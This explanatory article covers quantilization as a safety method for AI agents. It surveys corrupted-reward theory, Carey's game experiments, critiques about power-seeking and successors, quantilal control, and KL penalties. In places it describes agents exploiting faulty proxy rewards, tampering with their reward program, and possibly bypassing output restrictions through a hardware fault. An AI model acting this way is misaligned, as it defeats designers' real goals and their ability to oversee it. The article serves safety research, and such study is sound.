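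Dropping the human baseline spares designers from modelling human behaviour and lets the agent choose a good strategy that people would almost never try. But that baseline also made a quantilizer less likely to choose strange actions with high scores. In the invented trading example, three of the five actions earn at least $1,000, and one of those three sets off a market crash. A uniform draw among them would cause a crash one time in three, compared with one in 1,000 for Taylor's 0.1-quantilizer.

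Because the guarantee relies on counting states, it also depends on how designers describe the world. If they change the robot's model from treating the shower as one state to distinguishing 1,000 positions in it, the number of corrupt states rises from one to 1,000, even though the robot and the house haven't changed. This weakens the guarantee unless the model divides the rest of the house just as finely.

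The two approaches also treat harm differently. Taylor's bound applies to the expected harm from an action, with no limit on how large that harm can be. In a CRMDP, a state's true reward cannot fall below zero. A wasted afternoon and a market crash could both count as zero, so a 3 per cent chance of drawing a corrupt state may be acceptable in one case and disastrous in the other.

The δ-quantilizing agent also has to visit every state before it chooses one. This is harmless under the paper's assumption that the agent can always leave a state and go elsewhere. But if some mistakes are permanent, the agent could do serious damage while exploring.

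### Later work on corrupted rewards

By June 2026, the citation index Scopus listed 42 citations of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Later work on false rewards has drawn more visibly on its model of corruption and on decoupled feedback than on its quantilizer.

Everitt completed a doctorate at the Australian National University in May 2018. The following month, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the ways a reinforcement learning agent's goals can differ from its designers' and proposed remedies for each. They gave decoupled reward data its own section but did not give one to quantilization.

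In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which replaced this report, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues turned to a narrower problem, in which the agent itself interferes with the process that produces its reward. For example, an agent might rewrite the program that calculates its score. In their survey of earlier research, they credit the 2017 work with CRMDPs and decoupled feedback but do not mention quantilization. They look for designs in which tampering brings the agent no benefit, so that it has no reason to tamper however capable it becomes.

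Quantilization cannot offer that kind of assurance. It limits how often an agent picks a corrupt option, and the limit depends on the ratio of corrupt to good options. If a more capable agent discovers many new ways to tamper, the limit weakens.

Other researchers also used CRMDPs but tried to identify the corrupt states instead of choosing at random among good and bad ones. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does this for corruption that makes a state's reward differ sharply from the rewards of nearby states. It also points out that CRMDPs can describe systems that learn their rewards from people, including from their preferences, because people with limited judgement can teach a system the wrong reward. Kumar and colleagues used CRMDPs as the basis for *REALab* (2020), a framework for tampering experiments.

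Separate research assumes that an attacker falsifies a small fraction of the rewards an agent receives. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) proves that a modified form of Q-learning can then come close to its normal performance, with an extra error that grows with the square root of the fraction falsified. If most of the rewards from each state are accurate, an agent can use them to detect the false ones. It can't do this in a CRMDP, because a corrupt state shows the same false reward every time.

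## What happened when quantilizers were built and tested?

In 2019, Ryan Carey of Oxford University trained quantilizers to play three simple games with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, but in two of the three games, an agent that imitated human players earned even more.

In a forum post that February, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far and regretted that it had received so little attention. Carey thought this was partly because researchers did not know exactly what formal problem it solves that other methods do not. Carey's paper therefore defines such a problem before turning to the games.

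The paper was a workshop paper, although it is labelled in its header as a conference paper at ICLR 2019, a large machine learning conference. The Safe ML workshop at ICLR lists it under *Accepted papers*. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counts it as one of five papers on long-term safety among the 35 that the workshop accepted.

### The robust reward problem

Carey treats the true reward of an action *a* as the sum of a proxy reward *U*(*a*) and a hidden reward *I*(*a*). The agent has access only to the proxy reward. The hidden reward covers everything the designers care about but left out of the proxy.

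The agent also has human demonstrations, which serve as its base distribution. These are *k*-adequate if their average hidden reward is at least −*k*. The idea is that teachers who leave something out of their instructions should still get it right in their own behaviour. A driving instructor might never mention stopping for pedestrians, for example, but would stop for them. In the invented trading example, *k* is $600.

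In a robust reward problem, the goal is to find the strategy with the highest average true reward in the worst case that the demonstrations allow. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be.

| Hidden reward of any one action | Best strategy | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most *b*, with no lower limit | Quantilization | The quantilizer's average proxy reward − *k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
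| At least −*b*, with no upper limit | Maximization or imitation | The highest proxy reward − *b*, or the human's average proxy reward − *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | The human's average proxy reward − *k* |

Taylor's theorems cover the first row when *b* = 0, meaning hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey extends them to hidden benefits of up to *b*. The proof subtracts *b* from every hidden reward so that none is positive, applies Taylor's bound, and adds *b* back.

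Even small hidden benefits can weaken the guarantee a lot. If each trade could do up to $100 of hidden good, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee would fall from $797 to −$103. The human's average damage of $600 might then be about $700 of harm minus $100 of good. The quantilizer could multiply the harm by ten, to $7,000, while the good stayed at about $100. Imitation would still guarantee $234.

In the second row, harm is limited but benefits are not. In the worst case for a quantilizer, every action it keeps does the maximum harm, while the actions it discards do enough good to make the human's average look acceptable. The quantilizer then does as much hidden harm as a maximizer could, but earns less proxy reward. If no trade can do more than $1 million of hidden harm, the maximizer would make at least $4 million, while the 0.1-quantilizer could lose about $993,000 on average. If the harm could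 reach $6 million, the maximizer could lose $1 million, and imitation would be the better choice.

Carey overstates this second result as a proof that no strategy can beat either guarantee. When the two guarantees differ, the strategy with the higher one beats the lower one. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no strategy can beat the higher guarantee.

If actions can be arbitrarily harmful or arbitrarily beneficial, the guarantee fails for any agent that doesn't imitate the human exactly. Such an agent must take some action more often than the human does, and another less often. The first could be enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, in amounts that cancel out in the human's average but not in the agent's.

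Carey thought this last case was the right model for a fully autonomous AI system, because such a system's actions could have huge effects, good or bad. Carey thought experiments were the main way to find out whether Taylor's assumption suits some narrower tasks.

### Three games with faulty rewards

Carey adapted three games from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments for testing reinforcement learning.

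| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Human runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for each step until the car reaches the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | The score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a finish line on the hill to the right. Reaching it ends the run, so an agent can collect more proxy reward by waiting on the hillside just short of the line.

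Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three joints. Forward lean is a reasonable proxy because players whose robot leaned further forward tended to do better. But an agent that maximizes only lean can tip the robot so far forward that it falls.

In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it there, scoring points indefinitely. Carey assumed that the designer wanted a high score without this trick, and subtracted a penalty for the share of time the ball spent between the bumpers. Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets Taylor's assumption, because its hidden reward is never positive.

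Carey played all the Mountain Car runs by hand. Carey reports recording 1,462 of the Hopper runs and says a student volunteer recorded another 2,273. These add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of recorded human play.

To build a *q*-quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network on these to predict what the player did in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. The imitator learned the same way from all the runs, so it was a quantilizer with *q* = 1. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 nodes. Video Pinball needed a larger network that could process images.

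Carey compared these agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms trained to maximize the proxy reward: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball. SARSA could play Mountain Car well when trained on the true reward, so its failure when trained on the proxy was not simply a failure to learn. Rainbow trained on 50 million frames of Video Pinball.

### What the agents did

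The maximizers exploited the faulty rewards in all three games. SARSA stayed on the hill, PPO leaned forward until the robot fell over, and Rainbow trapped the ball. Each earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than they did in every game.

Quantilizers compared much less favourably with imitation. Carey tested them with *q* at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, training each from five random starting points. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger *q* did not do much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

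In those two games, copying people beat the maximizer, and copying only the runs with the highest proxy reward gave slightly worse results than copying all the human runs.

Summaries of the experiment are more favourable than its results. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", and those baselines include imitation. Krakovna describes the quantilizer as earning more true reward than both imitation and reinforcement learning "on all the environments". The same claim appears in the description of the project's public code. The claim is correct for reinforcement learning, but only one quantilizer clearly outperformed imitation, and in only one game.

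### Why the theory did not predict the results

Carey expected quantilization to do best in Video Pinball, where it had a guarantee. It did best in Hopper, where it had none.

This is consistent with the theorems, which set a minimum for the quantilizer's average true reward in the worst case. A quantilizer can stay above that minimum and still do worse than an imitator. The theorems also apply to an exact quantilizer, and Carey points out two ways in which the trained agents fell short of one.

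First, the agents learned from a sample of human play and had no access to the full base distribution. A small *q* leaves very few runs to learn from. The top 1 per cent is about 38 runs in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. This may partly explain why such a strict cut helped only in Hopper.

The second is that a trained network only approximates the behaviour it copies. A small mistake can put a cloned agent in a situation that none of its examples cover, where it is likely to make further mistakes. An exact quantilizer's average proxy reward never falls as *q* shrinks. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy reward rose as *q* fell, but in Video Pinball there was no clear trend, which suggests that the approximation there was poor.

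The Hopper agents departed from the theory in another way. The human players' keys pushed each joint fully in one direction, fully in the other, or not at all. The trained agents instead applied the average of the pushes their networks predicted. If a network gave equal probability to a full push and no push, the agent applied half a push every time. No human player could have done this, so Taylor's bound does not cover it.

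Carey had nonetheless expected the 0.01-quantilizer to do well in Hopper, because the human runs with the most forward lean also tended to have a high true reward. A quantilizer that copied those runs benefited from this, while the maximizer leaned so far forward that the relationship no longer held. Carey concluded that quantilization may be useful in many cases where it has no guarantee, especially if the proxy reward is close to the true reward.

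### A similar idea in robot planning

Carey also reports that other researchers had independently rediscovered quantilization as a way of planning with a learned model. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a neural network to predict how a simulated robot arm would move, then used its predictions to choose actions. Their paper, *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, does not cite Taylor.

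The problem was that a planner can exploit errors in its model. If the planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, it may find some that are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions for those actions are unreliable. The predicted reward is a proxy for the reward the arm would actually earn.

To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues trained a second network on the action sequences in the training data. It learned to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a sequence of ten actions like those in the data. The planner then searched for the best codes rather than directly for the best actions, so its plans stayed close to what the first network had learned to predict.

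They tested the method on two tasks, reaching a target and pushing an object to a target, with 100 target positions for each. Planners that used other prediction models and searched directly over actions found plans with similar predicted rewards, but many of these plans failed when the arm carried them out. In the pushing task, some relied on the object moving without being touched, or on the arm passing through it. With the second network, the actual results closely matched the predictions, and the arm performed best.

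The method resembles quantilization in keeping an agent near a distribution where its proxy is reliable. But it has no fraction *q*, and Mishra and colleagues search for the single best set of codes instead of drawing at random from the best plans. The search does not discourage codes that would rarely occur by chance, so the chosen plan's probability ratio has no limit. Saying that the method rediscovered quantilization would therefore overstate the similarity.

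The base distribution is also very different from the one Taylor had in mind. The training data consisted of smooth random movements, which were useful because the network could predict their effects, not because they were examples of good behaviour.

### Experiments after 2019

Carey's games and the earlier grid of tiles in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* appear to be the only published experiments with agents that their designers called quantilizers. In its survey of related work, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) lists only these two and Taylor's paper as investigations of quantilization. Some researchers also treat best-of-*n* sampling as an approximate quantilizer, but that method has a separate history.

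Most of the posts listed on LessWrong's quantilization page are theoretical, and academic work on the definition has also continued. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, revises the formula to handle actions that have exactly the same proxy reward. Taylor and Carey let the designer rank tied actions in any order, and that order can determine which of them the quantilizer may choose. The revised formula instead divides the available probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

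Two projects at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research problems, came closer to new experiments. In 2023, one team set out to study variations on Taylor's algorithm but, according to its *AISC team report*, spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents and toy examples of Goodhart's law.

Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, then wrote *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for a more practical project at the 2025 camp. The project would build quantilization into a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent would start from a reference policy, such as a language model before reward training, and aim to reproduce the runs in which that policy scored above a chosen threshold. If the reference policy scores above the threshold in 1 per cent of runs, the result is a 0.01-quantilizer.

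A simple threshold makes learning difficult because a run just below it counts the same as a very poor one. Kolb therefore suggested replacing it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The simplest version effectively caps the reward, so the agent gains almost nothing by going far beyond the threshold.

Kolb also saw a problem with selecting whole runs when chance affects the outcome. Some runs score highly because the player was lucky, and an agent that copies them may learn to take bad gambles. Taylor's method avoids this because it ranks policies by expected reward, but Kolb thought that would be impractical for an agent that learns to choose one action at a time. Carey's quantilizers had the same weakness, since they learned from the runs that happened to score best.

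The plan was to test the algorithm on standard games with deliberately faulty rewards, or on small language models trained against a reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. Kolb thought the project had a decent chance of producing an academic paper, but it does not appear to have published any results by late 2026.

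## What did later theorists find wrong with quantilizers?

Theorists objected that designers can't tell how small *q* can safely be, that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize, and that it may still tend to seek power. How serious these problems are depends mostly on the base distribution. Two later proposals, quantilal control and aspiration-based agents, change the method itself.

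### Choosing *q*

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI describe how a designer would set *q* in principle. The designer estimates the proxy reward's average error under the base distribution, which serves as *k* in Taylor's guarantee, and decides on an acceptable risk *r*. Since a quantilizer's expected error is at most *k*/*q*, the designer sets *q* to *k*/*r*. In the invented trading example, *k* is $600, so a designer who can accept $6,000 of expected damage would set *q* to 0.1.

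Demski and Garrabrant object that the method gives no way to estimate *k* or to choose *r*. Rare disasters make *k* especially hard to estimate. Someone who watched 1,000 of the human trader's decisions would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crash, and might conclude that *k* is close to zero.

A designer could avoid choosing *r* by picking the *q* with the highest guaranteed true reward. When *k* is $600, that *q* is 0.1. But a small error in *k* can greatly change the result. If the designers estimate *k* at $490, the same rule gives a *q* of 1 in 10,000, and the system crashes the market every time. That estimate implies that a crash does at most $4.9 million of damage, slightly less than the $5 million it earns, so a crash counts as worthwhile under the rule.

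Demski and Garrabrant also warn that designers have a "knob to turn" that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the designers try 20 trades at each of three settings, with *q* at 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary profits rise as *q* falls, and the designers have about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no crash across all 60 trades. If they then try 0.001, each trade has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash.

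The objection is weaker for familiar tasks with long records. If people have made 30,000 similar trades without a crash, designers can be about 95 per cent confident that the human crash rate is below 1 in 10,000. They still have to assume that future conditions will resemble those in the record and that somebody would have noticed any harm.

### Building successors

Demski and Garrabrant also object that quantilization probably does not "tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

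The base distribution limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer, but it gives the quantilizer no reason to avoid building one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the rewrites a human programmer might make to the agent would remove quantilization. A 0.1-quantilizer could then choose such a rewrite up to 1 time in 100. Over 100 separate rewrites, the chance of losing quantilization at some point could reach 63 per cent, and a maximizing successor would have no reason to restore it.

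In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski (2020) revised an earlier design based on quantilizers but began to suspect that they "aren't the right starting point". One difficulty arises if designers use a quantilizer to search for a powerful question-answering system. A random draw from the best-scoring systems is likely to be safe only if the well-intentioned ones far outnumber the malicious ones.

A possible repair is to start with a system that people already trust and quantilize only over small changes to it. Designers then need to assume only that few of these changes are catastrophic. However, the trusted system has to be the same kind as the one they want to train, such as a large neural network, because otherwise it is hard to generate close variants.

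### Power-seeking

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that many kinds of agent tend to seek power, including some that do not maximize. They use "power" to mean the ability to reach a wide range of future states, so an agent has more power if it stays alive and keeps its options open.

Their argument depends on retargetability, meaning that changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour from one set of outcomes to another. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, or with him surviving and reaching either a cherry or an apple. A maximizer chooses death if death has the highest utility, but swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes it choose survival. Each goal that favours death therefore has two variants that favour survival.

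More generally, suppose every goal that makes an agent favour outcomes in set *A* over those in set *B* can be rearranged in *n* ways that make the agent favour *B*, and that no two of the resulting goals are the same, even when they come from different starting goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least *n* times as many make the agent favour *B* as make it favour *A*.

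They prove this for quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform, meaning that every available outcome is equally likely. The set *B* must also contain *n* copies of *A*, just as the two survival outcomes in Pac-Man contain two copies of the single death outcome. Three different utilities can be assigned to the three Pac-Man outcomes in six ways. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution would choose death with the following probabilities.

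| Rank of death | Number of goals | *q* = 1/3 | *q* = 1/2 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Second | 2 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Last | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

When *q* is one third or one half, death is more likely than survival for two of the goals and less likely for the other four. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer ignores its goal, and survival is more likely for all six goals because two of the three outcomes are survival.

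Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for agents that choose uniformly among outcomes above a threshold. This version applies to the δ-quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues, which chooses its final state this way.

Taylor's quantilizer instead starts from human behaviour, which is far from uniform. Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem does not cover it either. The theorem is about agents whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of their options, but a human base distribution can give very different probabilities to two plans with the same expected utility.

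They conjecture that the quantilizer result extends to any base distribution in which every outcome in *B* is at least as likely as every outcome in *A*. A human-like distribution would usually fail this condition if *B* contained extreme ways of gaining power, because people rarely attempt them.

Taylor's cost bound shows when a quantilizer does not have the tendency. If *A* and *B* cover all possible outcomes, and the base distribution gives *B* a total probability below *q*/2, the quantilizer chooses *B* less than half the time, whatever its goal.

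This exception applies only to things that people rarely do. Most people also try to stay alive, save money and keep their options open, and a quantilizer based on human behavior would too. If *q* is less than twice the base probability of *B*, the bound no longer rules out a preference for *B*.

The theorem counts possible goals and does not estimate how likely designers are to choose each one. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

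### A quantilizer as a limited optimizer

In November 2021, a LessWrong user called itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer with a limited output. A *q*-quantilizer performs about as well as an optimizer that can use log₂(1/*q*) bits to specify its strategy. For a *q* of one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or 20 choices between two options.

The argument assumes that the quantilizer draws from completely random strategies, and it has two halves.

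- **The quantilizer can match the optimizer.** If a strategy takes *n* bits to describe, about 1 in 2ⁿ random strategies will amount to carrying it out. A quantilizer with *q* slightly below 1/2ⁿ therefore keeps only strategies that do at least as well as the best *n*-bit strategy.
- **The optimizer can match the quantilizer.** A short program can produce a long list of random-looking strategies. Somewhere in the first few multiples of 2ⁿ, there will almost certainly be one from the top 1/2ⁿ. The optimizer can specify it with about *n* bits by giving its position in the list.

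MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their inputs and outputs, and was generally dissatisfied with the approach. The author therefore considered quantilizers a failure.

The main reply is that a quantilizer does not have to start from random strategies. Almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer drawing from them would need a tiny *q* to make a cup of coffee. But if people steering the robot with a joystick succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would do better than they do.

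That quantilizer is still roughly equivalent to an optimizer with two bits of output, but the two bits are only used to pick one of four attempts that a person might have made. An optimizer that picks the best of four such attempts takes any particular action at most four times as often as a person would, which is also the limit for a 0.25-quantilizer. The equivalence therefore describes how much the system selects but not what it selects from, which is what safety depends on.

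The two designs may still differ in how they work internally. A powerful optimizer with a two-bit output might benefit from bypassing the restriction, such as by exploiting a hardware fault.

A quantilizer based on a model of people may also have almost nothing to choose from if the model is too accurate, because a nearly perfect predictor might give one action a probability close to 1 in each situation. One suggestion is to also vary the starting conditions. People often fail to consider a plan only because it did not come to mind, so small changes in circumstances could produce many different plans.

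### When harm is concentrated at the top

Stuart Armstrong considered the case where hidden harm rises with the proxy reward. If every high-scoring action is also very harmful, any quantilizer that scores well will do badly by the designers' real standard. Armstrong saw this mainly as a sign that the proxy was terrible.

In a more favourable case, such as the trading example, only the highest-scoring actions are dangerous. A quantilizer then does well unless *q* is so large that too many mediocre actions remain, or so small that only dangerous ones do.

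Armstrong suggested choosing among actions whose scores are within a set percentage of the maximum. This removes mediocre actions but makes it more likely that all the remaining ones are harmful. In the trading example, only causing a crash scores within 10 per cent of the maximum, so the modified agent would always cause one.

Armstrong's remedy was to cap the reward and make sure a safe plan can reach it. For instance, designers could ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave steel and simple machinery where the agent can use them. If people can see one safe way to make the paperclip, there are probably many similar ones.

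In the trading example, if profit is capped at $1,000, either kind of research scores as well as a crash. Choosing among these three actions in proportion to their base probabilities then causes a crash 1 time in 1,000, as often as the 0.1-quantilizer does. The cap removes the reason to prefer a crash, but the base distribution still makes a crash unlikely.

In 2023, Alex Altair asked on LessWrong why quantilizers do not also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In the trading example, a 0.1-quantilizer that also discarded the top 0.1 per cent of the base distribution would never cause a crash and would still earn about $1,788 on average. But this helps only if the harmful actions are at the very top. If they are among the actions that remain, the quantilizer becomes slightly more likely to choose them, because the same total probability is spread over fewer actions.

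### Quantilal control

In April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy adapted quantilization to agents that make many decisions in a row. The method, quantilal control, applies to a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty that is never negative. As in Taylor's method, the designers assume that a trusted policy incurs only a limited average penalty.

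The agent looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward after subtracting the worst hidden penalty consistent with that assumption. This worst case puts all the penalty on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately often, compared with the trusted policy. In symbols, the agent chooses a policy π to maximize

E_π[*R*] − η × max*ₛ* (*Z*_π(*s*)/*Z*_σ(*s*)).

Here *R* is the reward, σ is the trusted policy, and *Z*(*s*) is the share of time a policy spends in state *s*, usually with less weight on the distant future. The number η is the average hidden harm under the trusted policy. For example, if the trusted policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a storeroom and another policy spends 50 per cent, the ratio for that state is 50. If no other state has a higher ratio, the agent subtracts 50η from the second policy's expected reward.

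This replaces the choice of *q* with an estimate of η, which can be just as hard to obtain. It also requires the agent to know how its actions affect the environment.

The method's main advantage is that it handles long sequences of decisions without limiting the agent to sampling whole policies. If future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the agent can use a policy that depends only on its current state, though it may still have to choose actions at random. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that approximates such a policy in polynomial time, which means the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that the exact policy can also be found in polynomial time.

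Quantilal control avoids the compounding problem with repeated choices by assuming that hidden harm belongs to individual states and adds up over time. If the state includes a count of consecutive aggressive days, quantilal control can handle the trader who crashes the market on the tenth. The trusted policy almost never reaches a count of ten, so a policy that often did would have an enormous ratio. But to cover the million trades that spell out a computer program, the state would have to record the entire sequence, which would create far too many states for the algorithm.

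### Aspirations instead of a ranking

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent an acceptable range of results, called an aspiration, instead of a score to increase. The range can cover several measures at once. For example, an aspiration could be to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each.

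With a single measure, the agent works roughly as follows.

1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could achieve, and checks that the aspiration is feasible.
2. It picks a candidate action freely, using whatever safety criteria the designers have chosen.
3. If that action would lead to too low or too high a total, it picks another that pulls the average the other way.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total into the acceptable range.
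5. It sets a new aspiration for the state it reaches and repeats the process.

Suppose the trading system's aspiration is an expected profit of exactly $1,000. If it first picks the index fund, which earns $300, it can balance this with long research, which earns $3,000. It would then buy the fund about 74 per cent of the time and do the research otherwise.

Over several steps, the agent adjusts its aspiration so that the average over all possible next states stays on target. If its model of the environment is correct, the expected total will fall within the original range. Preparing the agent takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the computation is manageable. However, the proof covers only finite environments in which the agent can never return to an earlier state.

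Dima and colleagues distinguish their method from quantilization. A quantilizer gives some probability to every feasible result above a threshold, including the highest. An aspiration-based agent may also start with a range that extends to the maximum, but the upper limit can later fall below the highest result it could achieve. They can modify the algorithm to behave like a quantilizer for a single measure, but not for several.

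The agent does not need a base distribution, but it also loses the protection that a base distribution provides. An expected profit of $1,000 limits the chance of a $5 million crash to about 1 in 5,000, but an illegal trade that earned exactly $1,000 would satisfy the aspiration every time, even if no trusted human would make it.

The approach therefore relies heavily on its safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. They also suggest favouring actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, which would bring back something like a base distribution. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria and keep some randomness in the choice of action, by analogy with quantilizers.

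An aspiration can also itself be dangerous. An agent told to make a few trillion paperclips and no more could still conflict with people who wanted to stop it, so designers would also need a way to reject harmful tasks.

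## Does a KL penalty give the same protection as a quantilizer?

A KL penalty and a quantilizer both keep an AI system close to a trusted base distribution. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas a KL penalty limits an average over everything the policy does. Under a KL penalty, a policy can therefore stay close on average and still take a rare, harmful action thousands of times as often as the base distribution does. The KL penalty offers a similar cap only when the proxy reward is bounded and the penalty is large compared with the reward's range.

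In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell call quantilization "closely related" to the KL-penalized training of systems such as ChatGPT. They also identify a problem with both methods when the base distribution is a learned model.

### What a KL penalty rewards

The KL divergence of a policy π from a base distribution *p* is

KL(π‖*p*) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/*p*(*a*)).

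The KL divergence takes the logarithm of each action's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base distribution, and averages it over the actions the policy takes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

KL-penalized training looks for the policy with the highest value of

E_π[*U*] − β × KL(π‖*p*),

where *U* is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

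ln π(*a*) = ln *p*(*a*) + *U*(*a*)/β + constant.

Taking exponentials of both sides then gives

π(*a*) = *p*(*a*) exp(*U*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula makes each action more or less likely according to its score, but never discards an action that the base distribution might take. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that if the base distribution makes two outputs equally likely, their relative probability under the formula depends only on the difference in their scores. A difference of β makes the better-scoring output about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and 10β makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

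A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions. If the market crash in the invented trading example earned $5 billion instead of $5 million, the 0.1-quantilizer would behave exactly as before, but a KL-penalized trader with β unchanged could go from almost never causing a crash to always causing one.

### The same divergence with different risks

Every action that a *q*-quantilizer takes has a probability ratio of 1/*q*, so the average logarithm is ln(1/*q*). For *q* = 0.1, that is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. (If the cut splits an action's probability, the divergence is slightly lower.)

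The converse does not hold. A policy with a KL divergence of ln 10 can have probability ratios far above ten, because a large ratio on one action can be offset by ratios below one on the others. Suppose a trader causes a crash with probability *x* and otherwise behaves like the human, whose crash probability is 0.0001. Its KL divergence is

*x* ln(*x*/0.0001) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/0.9999).

The KL divergence equals ln 10 when *x* is about 0.32. The trader then causes a crash about 3,200 times as often as the human, while a quantilizer with the same KL divergence causes one ten times as often.

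This is also almost exactly the policy that earns the most profit within that KL budget. The formula produces it when β is about $592,000. At that value, the $3,000 from long research is too small to matter, so nearly all the change in the policy is an increase in the probability of the crash.

| Trader | KL divergence | Crash | Research | Index fund or bank | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
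| Human | 0 | 0.01% | 10% | 90% | $834 | $600 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | $6,797 | $6,000 |
| Best KL-penalized trader | 2.3 | 32% | 7% | 61% | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |

Raising β to about $2.2 million lowers the crash probability to the quantilizer's 0.1 per cent. But the trader then does everything else almost exactly as the human does, leaving the money in the bank or an index fund 90 per cent of the time. It earns about $5,330 and does $6,000 of damage, a net loss of about $670, whereas the quantilizer gains a net $797.

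The gap between the two methods widens for rarer actions, because the quantilizer's limit falls in proportion to an action's base probability, while the KL limit falls roughly with the logarithm of that probability.

| Base probability of the harmful action | Highest probability for a 0.1-quantilizer | Highest probability at a KL divergence of ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 32% |
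| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |

Much smaller KL budgets leave a similar gap. A budget of 0.01 nats still allows a crash probability of about 0.38 per cent, 38 times the human's.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models against automatic checkers, points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. It applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that the probability of any fixed set of exploits can change by at most √(KL/2). When the KL divergence is ln 10, this bound is above 1, so it places no restriction on the change in probability.

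### When the reward is bounded

The KL-penalized optimum does cap the probability ratio if the proxy reward has a lowest and a highest possible value. From the formula, an action's probability ratio is exp(*U*(*a*)/β)/*Z*. The numerator is at most exp(*U*_max/β). *Z* is the base distribution's average of exp(*U*/β), so it is at least exp(*U*_min/β). The ratio is therefore at most

exp((*U*_max − *U*_min)/β).

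To match a quantilizer's cap of 1/*q*, designers would set β to the reward range divided by ln(1/*q*). In the trading example, the range is almost $5 million and ln 10 is about 2.3, so β is $2.2 million, the value that kept the crash probability at 0.1 per cent.

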